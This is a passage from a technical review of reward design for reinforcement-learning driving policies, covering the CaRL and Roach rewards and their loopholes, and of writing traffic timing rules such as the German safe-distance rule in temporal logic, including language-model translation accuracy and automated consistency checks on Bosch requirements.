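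A realistic collision penalty could stop a policy from learning to drive, because while it still crashes constantly, its best option is never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. To choose the true value, they propose assigning every outcome a value in money, as governments already do for deaths. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

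### Terms that work against each other

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Many of the rewards added the terms together without giving safety priority. Many also gave the same penalty for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine left out comfort, and none adapted to the driving context, such as the weather. Two penalised hard braking. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that this penalty may conflict with safety, and it would conflict with the deadline in Example A.

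They also describe a car whose only route is blocked by a fixed obstacle. If the reward deducts points for waiting, the car may eventually score higher by driving into the obstacle. The junction reward above deducts 0.05 points for each second of waiting, so after 200 seconds the car has lost more points than it would by crashing. The 20-second limit prevents this in training, and a designer who compared only short traces would miss the problem.

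Abouelazm and colleagues found no automatic method for validating driving rewards, and they consider some of the eight checks impractical to do by hand in complex traffic. In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Gu (2024) automated part of the work with a model checker. This is a program that can explore every state a mathematical model can reach and report any that break a stated condition. Gu modelled a car turning left at a junction and represented its control software as timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. One automaton triggers sensor readings and decisions at fixed intervals, and others choose and carry out the actions. A separate state machine keeps scores for safety, progress and comfort. All three rise during normal driving, but when the car gets too close to an obstacle, the safety score falls and the other two stop rising.

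One of Gu's conditions was that the weighted total of the three scores must never be above zero while the car is too close to an obstacle. Gu was also designing an ordinary reward function alongside the machine, and checks of this kind showed that its weights were wrong, because the points accumulated for progress exceeded the penalty for unsafe driving. The checks ran in under 20 seconds, and Gu used them to choose better weights before training.

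The condition is only a rough guide because it concerns the running total, whereas training depends on whether a safer run would have scored higher. A car that has already earned 50 points loses as much by driving unsafely as one that has earned none.

Simulations with Gu's model also revealed a timing fault unrelated to the reward. When the car read its sensors every two time units instead of every one, it came too close to the obstacle in some of the 100 simulations, even with a safety filter restricting its actions. Rounding the measurements to one decimal place had the same effect. These results cover only one junction and a simplified car.

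### The case for a simple reward

Using fewer reward terms can also avoid conflicts between them. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) compared a reward based on route completion with the one used to train Roach, an earlier learned driver. Roach's reward adds up terms for speed, position and direction. They trained policies on each reward with PPO and varied the batch size, the number of samples used for each network update. They then tested the policies in CARLA, where the driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

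With batches of 256 samples per update, training on Roach's reward produced a driving score of 34, compared with 21 for the simple reward. With batches of 1,024, the score for Roach's reward fell to 2, while the score for the simple reward rose to 38. On many routes, training on Roach's reward got stuck on standing still, which earned high rewards for position and direction. Larger batches matter because they let engineers collect experience from many simulators at once.

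Roach's reward also had a timing loophole. It gave the full speed reward to a car stopped at a red light, and lights in CARLA stay red much longer than green. Early in training, some policies learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red.

In CaRL, the reward at each step is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … − T,

where RC is the percentage of the route completed during that step. A full route is therefore worth at most 100 points. Minor infractions enter as factors p between 0 and 1. The speeding factor, for example, falls from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. If a forecast shows the car hitting something within a second, a factor of 0.5 halves its reward for the next 500 steps. Major infractions, such as collisions, running a red light or leaving the road, end the run, so the car forfeits the rest of the route. T is an extra penalty of 1 point for collisions and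 red lights, and is otherwise zero.

Jaeger and colleagues then trained on 300 million samples, with 16,384 per update. The resulting policy scored 64 on 36 CARLA routes with staged hazards. Roach scored 22 with its original training settings, and PlanT, which learned by imitation, scored 62. PDM-Lite, a set of hand-written rules with advance information about the hazards, scored highest at 73. All of these planners received the true positions of nearby traffic, so the results don't measure the effect of sensor errors.

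The second test used nuPlan, a simulator based on 15-second clips of recorded traffic. CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other cars followed the recording and 90.6 when they reacted to it. The best earlier purely learned planner scored 89.6 and 82.7, and a rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1. Under the original reward, a car that finished its route before the clip ended had no reward left to lose, which led policies to drive aggressively. Jaeger and colleagues therefore reserved 60 of the reward's 100 points for getting through the clip without a major infraction.

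CaRL's best nuPlan scores, 93.9 and 93.1, came from a version whose reward added up terms for progress, comfort, speed and near-collisions in the same proportions as the benchmark. That version also trained on twice as much data, so the new reward may not explain the whole gain. In preliminary CARLA experiments, the summed reward made driving worse. A summed reward can evidently work well when the simulator keeps the car from settling into standing still, as nuPlan does by starting it at the recorded human driver's speed.

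CaRL's reward fails the preference check because a car that crashes halfway earns about 49 points and a parked car earns none. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty T small so that a policy early in training isn't punished for setting off. The failure is less alarming because finishing the route safely scores higher than either, but the reward still gives a car that cannot drive safely no reason to stay parked. It also scores always stopping halfway the same as finishing half of all trips and never starting the others, a weakness that Knox and colleagues point out in progress rewards generally.

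A designer can also adapt the risk-tolerance check to the more common choice of whether to wait for a pedestrian. On a one-kilometre route, with CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h and its training settings of ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, the road ahead is worth only about 4.6 points after discounting. Waiting 8 seconds cuts this to about 2.0. A crash forfeits the 4.6 points and subtracts 1 more, so going ahead scores higher on average than waiting whenever the collision risk is below about 45%. If going ahead also triggers the near-collision factor, the threshold falls to about 8%. These thresholds show how much collision risk is worth taking under this reward, but they do not predict how the car drives, since the trained policy hit very few pedestrians.

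Self-play, in which a policy learns by driving among copies of itself, has produced the most impressive distances between incidents. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), the 2025 system Gigaflow drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or off-road incidents. That is farther than the average American drives between police-reported crashes, but the other drivers were copies of the same policy. That paper's own policies did not match Gigaflow's performance. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps, with vehicles that all handled alike. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

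Gigaflow is also weak evidence for simple rewards. According to Jaeger and colleagues, its reward has several terms whose weights vary randomly during training, and engineers choose the final weights afterwards. Gigaflow scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, slightly above CaRL's best score, after training on about a thousand times as many samples.

### Which checks would catch a missed deadline

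CaRL's reward has one explicit time limit: in CARLA, the run ends if the car has barely moved for 90 seconds. The reward has no term for arriving sooner, so any incentive to hurry comes from discounting. It also has no term for how quickly the car reacts to a pedestrian.

The preference check shows how the comfort limit affects Example A if the designer compares a stop that meets the deadline with one that misses it, but not if the designer compares a crash with a parked car. The nuPlan version sets a comfort limit of 4.05 m/s² on braking. Stopping from 36 km/h within the 2-second deadline takes at least 5 m/s², which reduces the car's progress reward by about 8% for the rest of the clip. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds and misses the deadline, but incurs no penalty if the car stays clear of the pedestrian. The late stop therefore earns a higher reward. In CARLA the limit is 20 m/s²,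 so neither stop incurs a comfort penalty.

Looking for missing attributes would also catch the fault, but only if the deadline is on the designer's list. Even a very small lateness penalty passes that check, so the designer still has to work out whether being late earns more reward than being on time, as in the braking examples of the previous section. The risk-tolerance check can help by showing how many punctual stops make up for one late stop, but someone must first decide what rate of late stops is acceptable.

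A search for loopholes can find missed deadlines after training if the logs record when each event happened. Without those times, a reviewer can't tell whether the indicator was on for long enough. The shaping check finds terms that discourage punctuality, such as penalties for indicating or for braking hard, but it can't reveal that the reward leaves out a deadline. The redundancy check could raise a false alarm, because a fixed penalty for lateness overlaps with a penalty per second, but a designer may want both.

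Weights chosen by trial and error are worth retesting if the control rate changes, but knowing how they were chosen cannot reveal a missed deadline. An incomplete description of the reward is more serious, because nobody can calculate the penalty for a late stop without the step length and the discount factor.

Model checking is the best method for checking deadlines because its models contain clocks and it can search every run of a model for a late response. Gu's conditions for the reward covered distance, progress and comfort, so checking them would not have revealed a late response. To look for a late stop, the model checker needs a condition that specifies which events start and stop the clock and how many seconds may pass between them.

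## Writing timing requirements in a formal language

A model checker needs a more precise definition of a late stop than English provides. For example, "Stop within 2 seconds of detecting a pedestrian" does not specify whether the car may drive off again a moment later, or what it should do if the pedestrian disappears behind a van. Engineers therefore write such requirements in temporal logics, which are formal languages for describing how a situation changes over time.

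### What each language can express

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines predicates with "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and a few operators for time, such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Mehdipour and colleagues give an example formula that means "always, if a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until she reaches the pavement". LTL deals only with the order of events, so the formula can be true whether the car slows down for two seconds or two minutes. "Until" also requires the second event to happen, so if the pedestrian never reaches the pavement, the formula is false however carefully the car drives.

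LTL can express a deadline indirectly if the control steps have a fixed length. At ten steps a second, "within 2 seconds" becomes "now, or at the next step, or at the one after that", and so on to the twentieth. *SanDRA* (2025), a paper on a decision-making system for automated vehicles, notes that conversion tools can rewrite traffic rules from other temporal logics in a version of LTL for finite traces. A deadline rewritten as a number of steps is correct for only one control rate.

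Metric temporal logic (MTL) avoids the problem by attaching a time interval to each operator. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example "slow down until[0,5] stopped", which means the car slows down continuously and comes to a complete stop within 5 seconds.

Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the intervals and adds measured quantities, so a predicate can be a comparison such as "speed < 13.9 m/s". In the survey, STL was the most common choice for rules of the road, partly because it also yields a robustness score. A later section explains how to use this score for training.

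In practice, MTL and STL overlap. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues wrote German motorway rules in MTL in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020). Their software checks whether each predicate is true, then passes the results to a program that checks the formula. Huang, Mair and colleagues reused one of these formulas in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and called it STL, because they wanted the score. *TR2MTL* (2024) recommends MTL for sampled signals and STL for continuous ones, but many STL tools also work on samples.

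Duration calculus can add up separate stretches of time. Consider the requirement that in any one minute, a car may spend at most 6 seconds in total closer than the safe distance. The other three logics have no compact way to write this. In duration calculus it is short:

for every interval of at most 60 seconds, ∫ too_close ≤ 6 seconds,

where the integral is the total time for which the predicate "too_close" was true. The drawback is that no algorithm can decide, for every formula in the full language, whether any trace satisfies it. Komp, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Show, Don't Tell*, avoid this in their work on heart pacemakers by using a restricted version with discrete time and bounded intervals. The restriction costs them little because a pacemaker's timing repeats with every heartbeat, and it never has to wait for an unlimited time.

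### When a formula is true of a trace

*ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) exactly defines the main operators for a trace recorded at regular steps. With times in seconds, these definitions amount to the following.

| Operator | Usual letter | True at time t if |
|---|---|---|
| always[a,b] p | G | p is true at every moment from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a,b] p | F | p is true at one or more moments from t + a to t + b |
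| p until[a,b] q | U | q is true at some moment from t + a to t + b, and p is true from t until just before that moment |
| historically[a,b] p | H | p is true at every moment from t − b to t − a |
| once[a,b] p | O | p is true at one or more moments from t − b to t − a |

Without an interval, the first three operators extend forward to the end of the trace, and the last two extend back to its beginning. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first moment.

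Suppose a car starts slowing down at time 0, coasts at constant speed for half a second, then brakes again and stops at 4.2 seconds. At time 0, "Eventually[0,5] stopped" is true because the car stops within 5 seconds, but "Slow down until[0,5] stopped" is false because the car does not slow down while it coasts.

"Rise(p)" is true only at the moment when p changes from false to true. The arrow in "p → q" means "if p, then q". The whole statement is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. Many mistakes in timing formulas come from overlooking the case where p is false.

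### Translating Examples A and B

Example A needs two predicates. "Detected" is true while the perception software reports a pedestrian. "Stopped" is true when the speed is close enough to zero, which requires a tolerance because speed measurements are never exact. Maierhofer and colleagues use 0.01 m/s. The response is "eventually[0,2] stopped", and the trigger is the moment of detection. A first attempt might therefore be

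rise(detected) → eventually[0,2] stopped.

This looks right but is nearly useless. Without an "always", it covers only a pedestrian detected at the trace's first moment. If the car detects a pedestrian 5 seconds into the run and drives on without braking, the trace still satisfies it. The correct version applies the condition at every moment:

always( rise(detected) → eventually[0,2] stopped ).

The word "rise" also matters. Suppose the car detects a pedestrian at 5 seconds, stops at 6.8 seconds and drives off at 9 seconds, while the pedestrian remains in view until 13 seconds. The formula above is true of this trace because it requires only one stop within 2 seconds after the detection. Without "rise", the formula would be false because it would require the car to be stopped at some point within 2 seconds after every moment the pedestrian was in view, including those after 9 seconds.

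The version with "rise" is closer to the English sentence, but most people would also want the car to wait. A designer could write

always( rise(detected) → eventually[0,2] (stopped until not detected) ).

Now the car must stay where it is until the pedestrian is out of view. But the first part of an "until" requirement need not hold if the second part is already true, so if the pedestrian disappears from view within 2 seconds, the car need not stop. This is dangerous if the pedestrian is walking behind a parked van, though sensible if they have stepped back onto the pavement.

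Example B requires the indicator to have been on for 3 seconds before the car moves sideways. A plausible translation starts the clock when the indicator comes on:

always( rise(indicator) → always[0,3] not sideways ).

A car that changes lane without indicating at all satisfies this formula, because the indicator never comes on and the left side of the arrow is never true. So does a car that indicates for 3 seconds, switches the indicator off and changes lane ten seconds later. The correct formula starts from the sideways movement and looks back:

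always( rise(sideways) → historically[0,3] indicator ).

This is false for both traces. Replacing "historically" with "once" would also give a wrong version, because a car could satisfy it by switching its indicator on for a tenth of a second just before it moves.

"Sideways" needs a threshold above zero, because a car that keeps its lane still drifts by a few centimetres, and each drift would otherwise count as an unsignalled manoeuvre. To follow the lane-keeping regulation instead, the designer would replace "sideways" with a predicate for crossing the line and keep the rest of the formula unchanged.

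### Example C and the German safe-distance rule

Maierhofer and colleagues formalised a rule very close to Example C. They gathered the legal sources, restated each rule in precise everyday language that lawyers could check, defined the predicates, and combined them in a formula. The sources for their safe-distance rule, R_G1, are paragraph 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation and Article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. In *SanDRA*'s translation, the German text requires a distance that is "generally" large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The same paragraph restricts when a driver may brake, and Maierhofer and colleagues made that a separate rule.

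"Generally" leaves room for exceptions without listing them. R_G1 has exactly one. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves too little room, the ego vehicle has a set time, t_c, to restore the safe distance, counted from the start of the cut-in. With shortened names for the predicates, the formula is

always( same_lane and in_front and not once[0,t_c] cut_in_starts → safe_distance ).

Everything to the left of the arrow describes when the rule applies. The software checks the formula separately for each other vehicle within sensor range.

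| Predicate | True if |
|---|---|
| same_lane | the two vehicles overlap at least one lane in common |
| in_front | the other vehicle's rear is further along the road than the ego vehicle's front bumper |
| cut_in_starts | the other vehicle is in more than one lane, including one of the ego vehicle's, and is moving across towards the ego vehicle, and this was not so at the previous step |
| safe_distance | the gap between the vehicles is larger than d_safe |

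The safe distance is the ego vehicle's braking distance minus that of the vehicle ahead, plus the distance the ego vehicle covers before it reacts:

d_safe = v²/(2a) − v_o²/(2a_o) + v × t_d.

Here v and v_o are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the other vehicle, a and a_o are their maximum braking decelerations, and t_d is the ego vehicle's reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set a to 10 m/s², a_o to 10.5 m/s², t_d to 0.3 seconds and t_c to 3 seconds.

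With these values, two cars travelling at 60 km/h need a gap of 5.7 metres, compared with 26.7 metres under the United Nations lane-keeping regulation. The cut-in at 15 metres in the original Example C therefore doesn't break R_G1.

The exemption matters more when the other car is slower. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 120 km/h and a car at 90 km/h cuts in 20 metres ahead, when d_safe is 35.8 metres. For 3 seconds after the cut-in starts, the left side of the arrow is false, so the short gap is not a violation. If the ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² throughout, the gap shrinks to 8.5 metres, but d_safe, which depends on both speeds, falls to 7.1 metres. The gap therefore exceeds d_safe when the exemption ends, with the ego vehicle about a third of a second behind the other car.

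Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, most of them from drone footage of German motorways. Only 63% complied with R_G1, and 37% complied with all the rules tested. A vehicle counts as non-compliant if it is too close for even one time step, so these figures don't distinguish a brief lapse from persistent tailgating.

In the version of R_G1 that Huang and colleagues printed, the interval after "once" is [t,t_c] instead of [0,t_c]. Intervals count from the present moment, so if t is the current time, the printed formula covers only cut-ins that started between t seconds and 3 seconds ago. One second into a run, that range includes only moments at or before the start of the run. After 3 seconds, the lower bound exceeds the upper one and the range is empty. The exemption therefore never applies to a cut-in that starts after the run has begun.

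The two versions give different results for the 120 km/h example if the cut-in starts 10 seconds into the run. The trace satisfies the original formula but violates the reprinted one as soon as the other car enters the lane. Huang and colleagues describe the rule in words just as the original does, so the interval is probably a misprint. A designer who copied the reprinted formula into a reward would penalise the car for other drivers' cut-ins.

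### Other formalised traffic rules

Of the nine motorway rules that Maierhofer and colleagues set out in full, only R_G1 has an explicit time interval, given in seconds. Most of the others forbid something at every moment, such as reversing or exceeding a speed limit. One forbids moving into the rightmost lane when another vehicle is about to join from the slip road. Its formula expresses "about to join" as "eventually on the main carriageway", with no time limit, so a vehicle that joins at any later point in the recording counts as about to join.

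Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, wrote German rules for dual carriageways in LTL. According to Mehdipour and colleagues, all of these formulas have the form "always, if this, then that". Formalising junction rules took longer. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) found only one earlier formalisation of junction rules among the works it reviewed, and used a logic designed for describing vehicles' positions relative to one another. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), then formalised rules for German junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither.

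Formulas can also describe the situations in which engineers test a car. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses STL to define disturbances from an international standard, including cut-ins, so software can recognise them in recordings or generate new ones.

Some projects start from existing traffic law. Manas and colleagues describe work on a digital version of the British Highway Code based on timed automata, and a prototype database of traffic regulations that the US Federal Highway Administration began developing in 2021. They note that encoding an entire traffic code is laborious, so researchers usually begin with one type of road.

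### Decisions behind a formula

A formula must specify details that an English sentence can leave vague. In R_G1, the 3 seconds begin when the other car first overlaps the ego vehicle's lane. A car 1.8 metres wide that drifts across the line at 0.5 m/s takes 3.6 seconds to cross it, so the exemption ends before the car is fully in the lane. Starting the 3 seconds when the whole car is in the lane would give the ego vehicle more time but leave it too close for longer.

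The designer also has to decide what interrupts a timer. In Example B, one step with the indicator off restarts the 3 seconds, as intended. But because the indicator lamp flashes, a predicate that uses the lamp's state turns false once or twice every second, and no lane change can comply. The predicate has to use the state of the switch or the command that sets the indicator flashing.

Brief sensor dropouts affect Example A differently. If the software loses the pedestrian for one step and finds them again, "detected" rises a second time, which starts a second deadline. The first deadline still applies because the formula checks every trigger separately. A single timer that restarted at each detection would erase the first deadline, so a reward based on it would be more lenient than the formula. In R_G1, every new cut-in brings a new exemption, even if the same car repeats it, which creates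 a loophole that the next section covers.

At ten samples a second, "historically[0,3]" covers 31 samples because it includes both endpoints, so the 30-step counter in Example B is one step more lenient than the formula. Sampling can also miss an event that begins and ends between two samples. If a recording stops one second after a pedestrian appears, before the car has met or missed its deadline, the monitoring software needs a rule for scoring the case. Counting such cases as violations would make short recordings look worse than long ones.

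A rule's constants can affect what it requires more than its structure does. Maierhofer and colleagues list theirs as user-defined parameters, including a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer better than a person. Raising it to 1 second triples the required gap between two cars at 60 km/h, from 5.7 to 17.3 metres. The German text gives no figure for the reaction time or the recovery time, so whoever sets these constants is interpreting the law. Lawyers can check that interpretation more easily if the constants appear in the plain-language version of the rule as well as in the code.

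### Requirement patterns and structured English

Few engineers write temporal logic regularly, so researchers have collected patterns that recur in requirements, each with a ready-made formula. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses patterns such as "visit", which becomes "eventually p", and "avoid", which becomes "always not p". Example A fits a response pattern, "always, if the trigger occurs, the response follows within the limit". An engineer who fills in this pattern cannot forget the "always" but may still choose the wrong trigger.

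Structured English takes this further. Engineers who use FRET, a free tool from NASA, write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETish. A sentence has up to six parts in a fixed order: the part of the run in which the requirement applies, the condition that triggers it, the component responsible, the word "shall", the timing and the response. Example A would be

if pedestrian_detected the car shall within 2 seconds satisfy stopped.

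FRET turns the sentence into a formula. NASA (2022) lists ten timing words, including "immediately", "within", "for", "until" and "after", and 160 templates that cover the permitted combinations. FRET can also pass its formulas to model checkers and to software that monitors a running program. Example B fits the templates less well, because its 3 seconds come before the sideways movement that triggers the check.

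Because the order is fixed, writers must answer questions they might otherwise skip. NASA's tutorial starts with the requirement that an autopilot "shall maintain altitude whenever altitude hold is selected". To rewrite it, the writer has to decide which part of the run it applies to (all of it) and what triggers the response (altitude hold becoming selected). The result is "if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude".

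Even so, this sentence unexpectedly requires the autopilot to keep maintaining altitude after the pilot switches altitude hold off, because the condition only starts the obligation and nothing ends it. In another NASA presentation, the autopilot "shall always satisfy if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude". This version avoids the problem because the condition is part of the response, so it is checked at every moment. The two sentences contain such similar words that an engineer could easily pick the wrong one.

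### Translation by language models

Language models can draft a formula from an ordinary sentence, and researchers have measured how often the formula is correct. Ye and colleagues built a test of STL translation with requirements in English and Chinese from six fields, including driving and robotics. They also trained a small model to use tools for arithmetic and unit conversion. They compared this model with larger commercial ones by exact match with a reference formula, by human judgement of 100 translations in each language, and on about 200 requirements written by people.

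| Model | Exact match, English | Judged correct by people, English | Hand-written requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model from Ye and colleagues | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 51% |

Exact matching made the commercial models look much worse than they were, because it rejected correct formulas that named a signal differently or had a different but equivalent structure. By human judgement, all three models were right about half the time. Stronger models released since then may do better.

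Another model, GPT-5.4, most often erred by adding an operator for an event that the sentence didn't describe. Given a rule that applies if a current "surges past 75 amperes", it wrote "rise(current > 75)". The rule then applied only at the moment the current crossed 75 amperes, instead of for as long as it stayed above that level. This type of error appeared in 40% of the model's wrong answers. Errors in numbers or units and confusion over signal names each appeared in 35%, and some answers had more than one error.

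Ye and colleagues' own model wrote an incorrect formula for a requirement with a recovery interval. Whenever an antenna's pitch exceeded 0.8 degrees during a 120-second manoeuvre, it had to fall below 0.5 degrees within 15 seconds. The model placed this condition outside the "always", so the formula checked it only at the start of the manoeuvre. The first attempt at Example A failed in the same way.

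Some of the reference formulas were wrong too. One sentence required a robot's hand to stay within 5 centimetres of a target, but the reference formula allowed only 5 millimetres in each direction, so a model that translated the sentence correctly would have been marked wrong.

How accurately language models translate requirements into LTL varies widely with the test. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six language models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The most frequent faults were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and defining a predicate badly (29). In another 23 cases, a run could satisfy the formula but violate the requirement.

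The models got one requirement wrong in five out of six attempts. It allowed manual override except under two conditions, and a typical answer meant "if neither condition holds, override is permitted". When either condition holds, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true even if the system permits the override. The wrong version of Example B fails for the same reason.

A well-formed formula can also have the wrong meaning. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced valid LTL 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% of its formulas were equivalent to the intended ones. Schön and colleagues' translator picks from a fixed set of options instead of generating text, so every formula it produces is valid, though they point out that this does not guarantee the intended meaning. On a test with instructions for a mining robot, it made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best language model they had trained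 for the task, and it is small enough to run on a robot's own computer. Their translator also produces LTL, so it cannot express a deadline in seconds.

Sentence length is a poor guide to the risk of error. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success fell consistently as formulas grew larger and their time operators became more deeply nested, but less consistently as sentences grew longer. R_G1 takes only two sentences to describe, but its formula places one time operator inside another, so a draft of it needs careful checking.

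Ye and colleagues consider their model too inaccurate to use unsupervised in safety-critical systems. They recommend that experts review every formula it drafts. This safeguard depends on how well those experts can read temporal logic.

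## Checking that the specification says what was meant

Engineers can catch some mistakes in a formula by reading it carefully. They can catch others by running the formula on recorded traffic, or by having software search a whole set of requirements for conflicts before anyone trains a policy. When people call a formal specification auditable, they largely mean that it can be checked in these ways.

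### What "auditable" can mean

Anyone who runs the same formula on the same trace gets the same verdict, and that verdict concerns one particular requirement. By contrast, a return of 412 points combines punctuality, comfort and progress, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the car missed a deadline.

A specification can also be called auditable if every requirement has a documented source. For example, R_G1, the German safe-distance rule, comes from a paragraph of the Road Traffic Regulation. An auditor can trace each formula to the law or hazard it addresses, then check that each hazard has a formula covering it. The auditor can also find numbers that have no source this way, such as the 3-second recovery time in R_G1.

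A machine can also look for contradictions among the requirements. According to *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024), the car industry safety standard ISO 26262 requires specifications to be complete and consistent (free of contradictions).

A specification can be auditable in all these ways and still be wrong, because if a formula doesn't match what its designers meant, everyone who runs it gets the same wrong verdict.

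### Two sound rules that collide

Suppose a driverless shuttle must stay stopped for at least 10 seconds whenever it stops, so that passengers can get off. It must also move within 5 seconds of an all-clear, so that it doesn't block the road. As formulas, the two rules are

always( rise(stopped) → always[0,10] stopped )

always( rise(all_clear) → eventually[0,5] not stopped ).

Suppose one rule requires a shuttle to stay stopped for at least 10 seconds, and another requires it to move within 5 seconds of the all-clear. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but they conflict whenever the all-clear comes less than 5 seconds after the shuttle stops. For example, if the all-clear comes at second 2, the shuttle must move by second 7 but must not move before second 10. At second 2 it has broken neither rule, but it can no longer satisfy both.

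The basic consistency check tests only whether at least one trace satisfies all the requirements. These two requirements pass because a shuttle that gets its all-clear after 12 seconds can satisfy both.

If a designer turns both rules into penalties, the shuttle will break whichever rule carries the smaller penalty. Nobody will have made that choice deliberately, and the violations may look like a training failure. Comparing the returns of compliant and non-compliant traces won't help either, because no compliant trace exists once the early all-clear has arrived.

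One repair is to start the 5 seconds only when the shuttle has been stopped for long enough:

always( rise(all_clear and historically[0,10] stopped) → eventually[0,5] not stopped ).

If the all-clear lasts from second 2 onwards, the condition in brackets becomes true at second 10 and the shuttle has until second 15 to move. Another repair is to require that no all-clear come within 5 seconds of a stop. This is fine if the engineers control the all-clear signal. If the all-clear depends on when a pedestrian steps off the road, the new requirement only hides the conflict.

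### Searching for conflicts automatically

*rt-Inconsistency* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) defines this kind of conflict precisely. A set of requirements is rt-inconsistent ("rt" for real-time) if some finite trace breaks none of them but every continuation breaks at least one. The first 2 seconds of the shuttle's stop are such a trace.

Post and colleagues give the example of a car's infrared lamps. After a diagnostic request, the lamps must come on within 10 seconds but stay off for at least 6. Both rules can be met for a single brief request, but if the request lasts from second 4 to second 10, the lamps must be on by second 14 and off until second 16. They suggest ignoring the 6-second rule if another request was active in the previous 10 seconds, or limiting how long requests last and how soon they can recur.

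To find such conflicts, their software converts each requirement into an automaton with a clock, then combines these into one automaton that tracks all the clocks. A model checker searches the combined automaton for deadlocks, which are reachable situations with no permitted next step. For the shuttle, one deadlock occurs when the clock that started at the stop reads 7 and the clock that started at the all-clear reads 5, because staying put would break one rule and moving would break the other. The software also shows engineers the sequence of events that led to the deadlock.

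Post and colleagues tried this on six sets of requirements from car projects at Bosch, a large parts supplier. Each set had 9 to 17 requirements and had already passed a thorough manual review. All six passed the basic consistency check, but three were rt-inconsistent. Bosch's engineers accepted that the errors were real. To fix one set of ten requirements, they deleted two, changed five and added seven.

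Two other sets had no conflicts, and the model checker ran out of memory on the last. The number of requirements was a poor predictor of search time. One set of 13 took less than a second, while a set of 10 took an hour and a quarter.

Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, made larger searches practical by looking for conflicts between pairs of timed requirements. They applied their tool to ten more Bosch specifications, with about 1,800 requirements in total. The largest specification had 701 requirements and took just over four hours to check. In early results from this continuing project, the tool reported about 300 timing conflicts and nine requirements that could never have any effect. Bosch had already reviewed the requirements by hand several times, but still classed 100 of the findings as major. The remaining findings were awaiting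 classification and concerned requirements that newer ones had already replaced.

Nearly 70% of the issues raised in the project, including typos and duplicates, led to a change in the requirements. The rest led to a change in the formulas because the check had exposed problems in the translation into logic, which is also useful. The translation took considerable effort, but later changes usually took minutes.

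Checking timed requirements in pairs misses conflicts that arise only when three are combined. It can also report conflicts that another requirement rules out. *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (Jéron, Markey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that must answer every request after 3 to 4 time units and stay silent from 5 to 8 units after a repair signal. A request made 3 units after the signal would require an answer during the silence, so the two requirements conflict unless a third forbids requests during repairs. The paper's method therefore tests each suspected conflict against the remaining requirements. If the trace that shows the conflict violates one of them, the method adds that requirement to the group and searches again.

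A clean result shows only that some continuation complies, and that continuation may depend on other road users behaving conveniently. Jéron and colleagues mention a stricter test, which treats the problem as a game that the system must be able to win whatever its surroundings do. The search also accounts for physical limits only if someone has written them down. Example A, for instance, contains no contradiction, although no car can meet its 2-second deadline from motorway speed.

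### Requirements that never apply

An "if … then" requirement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so it is useless if other requirements ensure that the "if" part is never true. Logicians call such a requirement vacuous. *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) describes two rules for a driver-assistance function. One is that if the driver holds a button for more than 5 seconds, the function must not then stay off for more than 10 seconds. The other is that nobody ever holds the button for more than 3 seconds. The rules are consistent with each other, but the second prevents the first from ever applying.

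Software can detect a vacuous requirement by checking whether any permitted run reaches the point where the requirement could be broken. Post and colleagues checked over 200 requirements from ten Bosch components. Eight components had no vacuous requirements, one had a single vacuous requirement, and one was too large to check. In the larger study by Langenfeld and colleagues, vacuity was much rarer than timing conflicts. Vacuity is still worth checking for, because it is often a sign that another requirement is too strict.

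A trigger can also be possible but never occur in testing. If no pedestrian appears in 1,000 simulated drives, the car satisfies Example A in all of them. A test report should therefore give both the satisfaction rate and the number of times each trigger occurred. The policy itself may cause a low count. For example, a car that never changes lane never triggers the indicator rule in Example B, so it always satisfies that rule.

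### Replaying recorded driving

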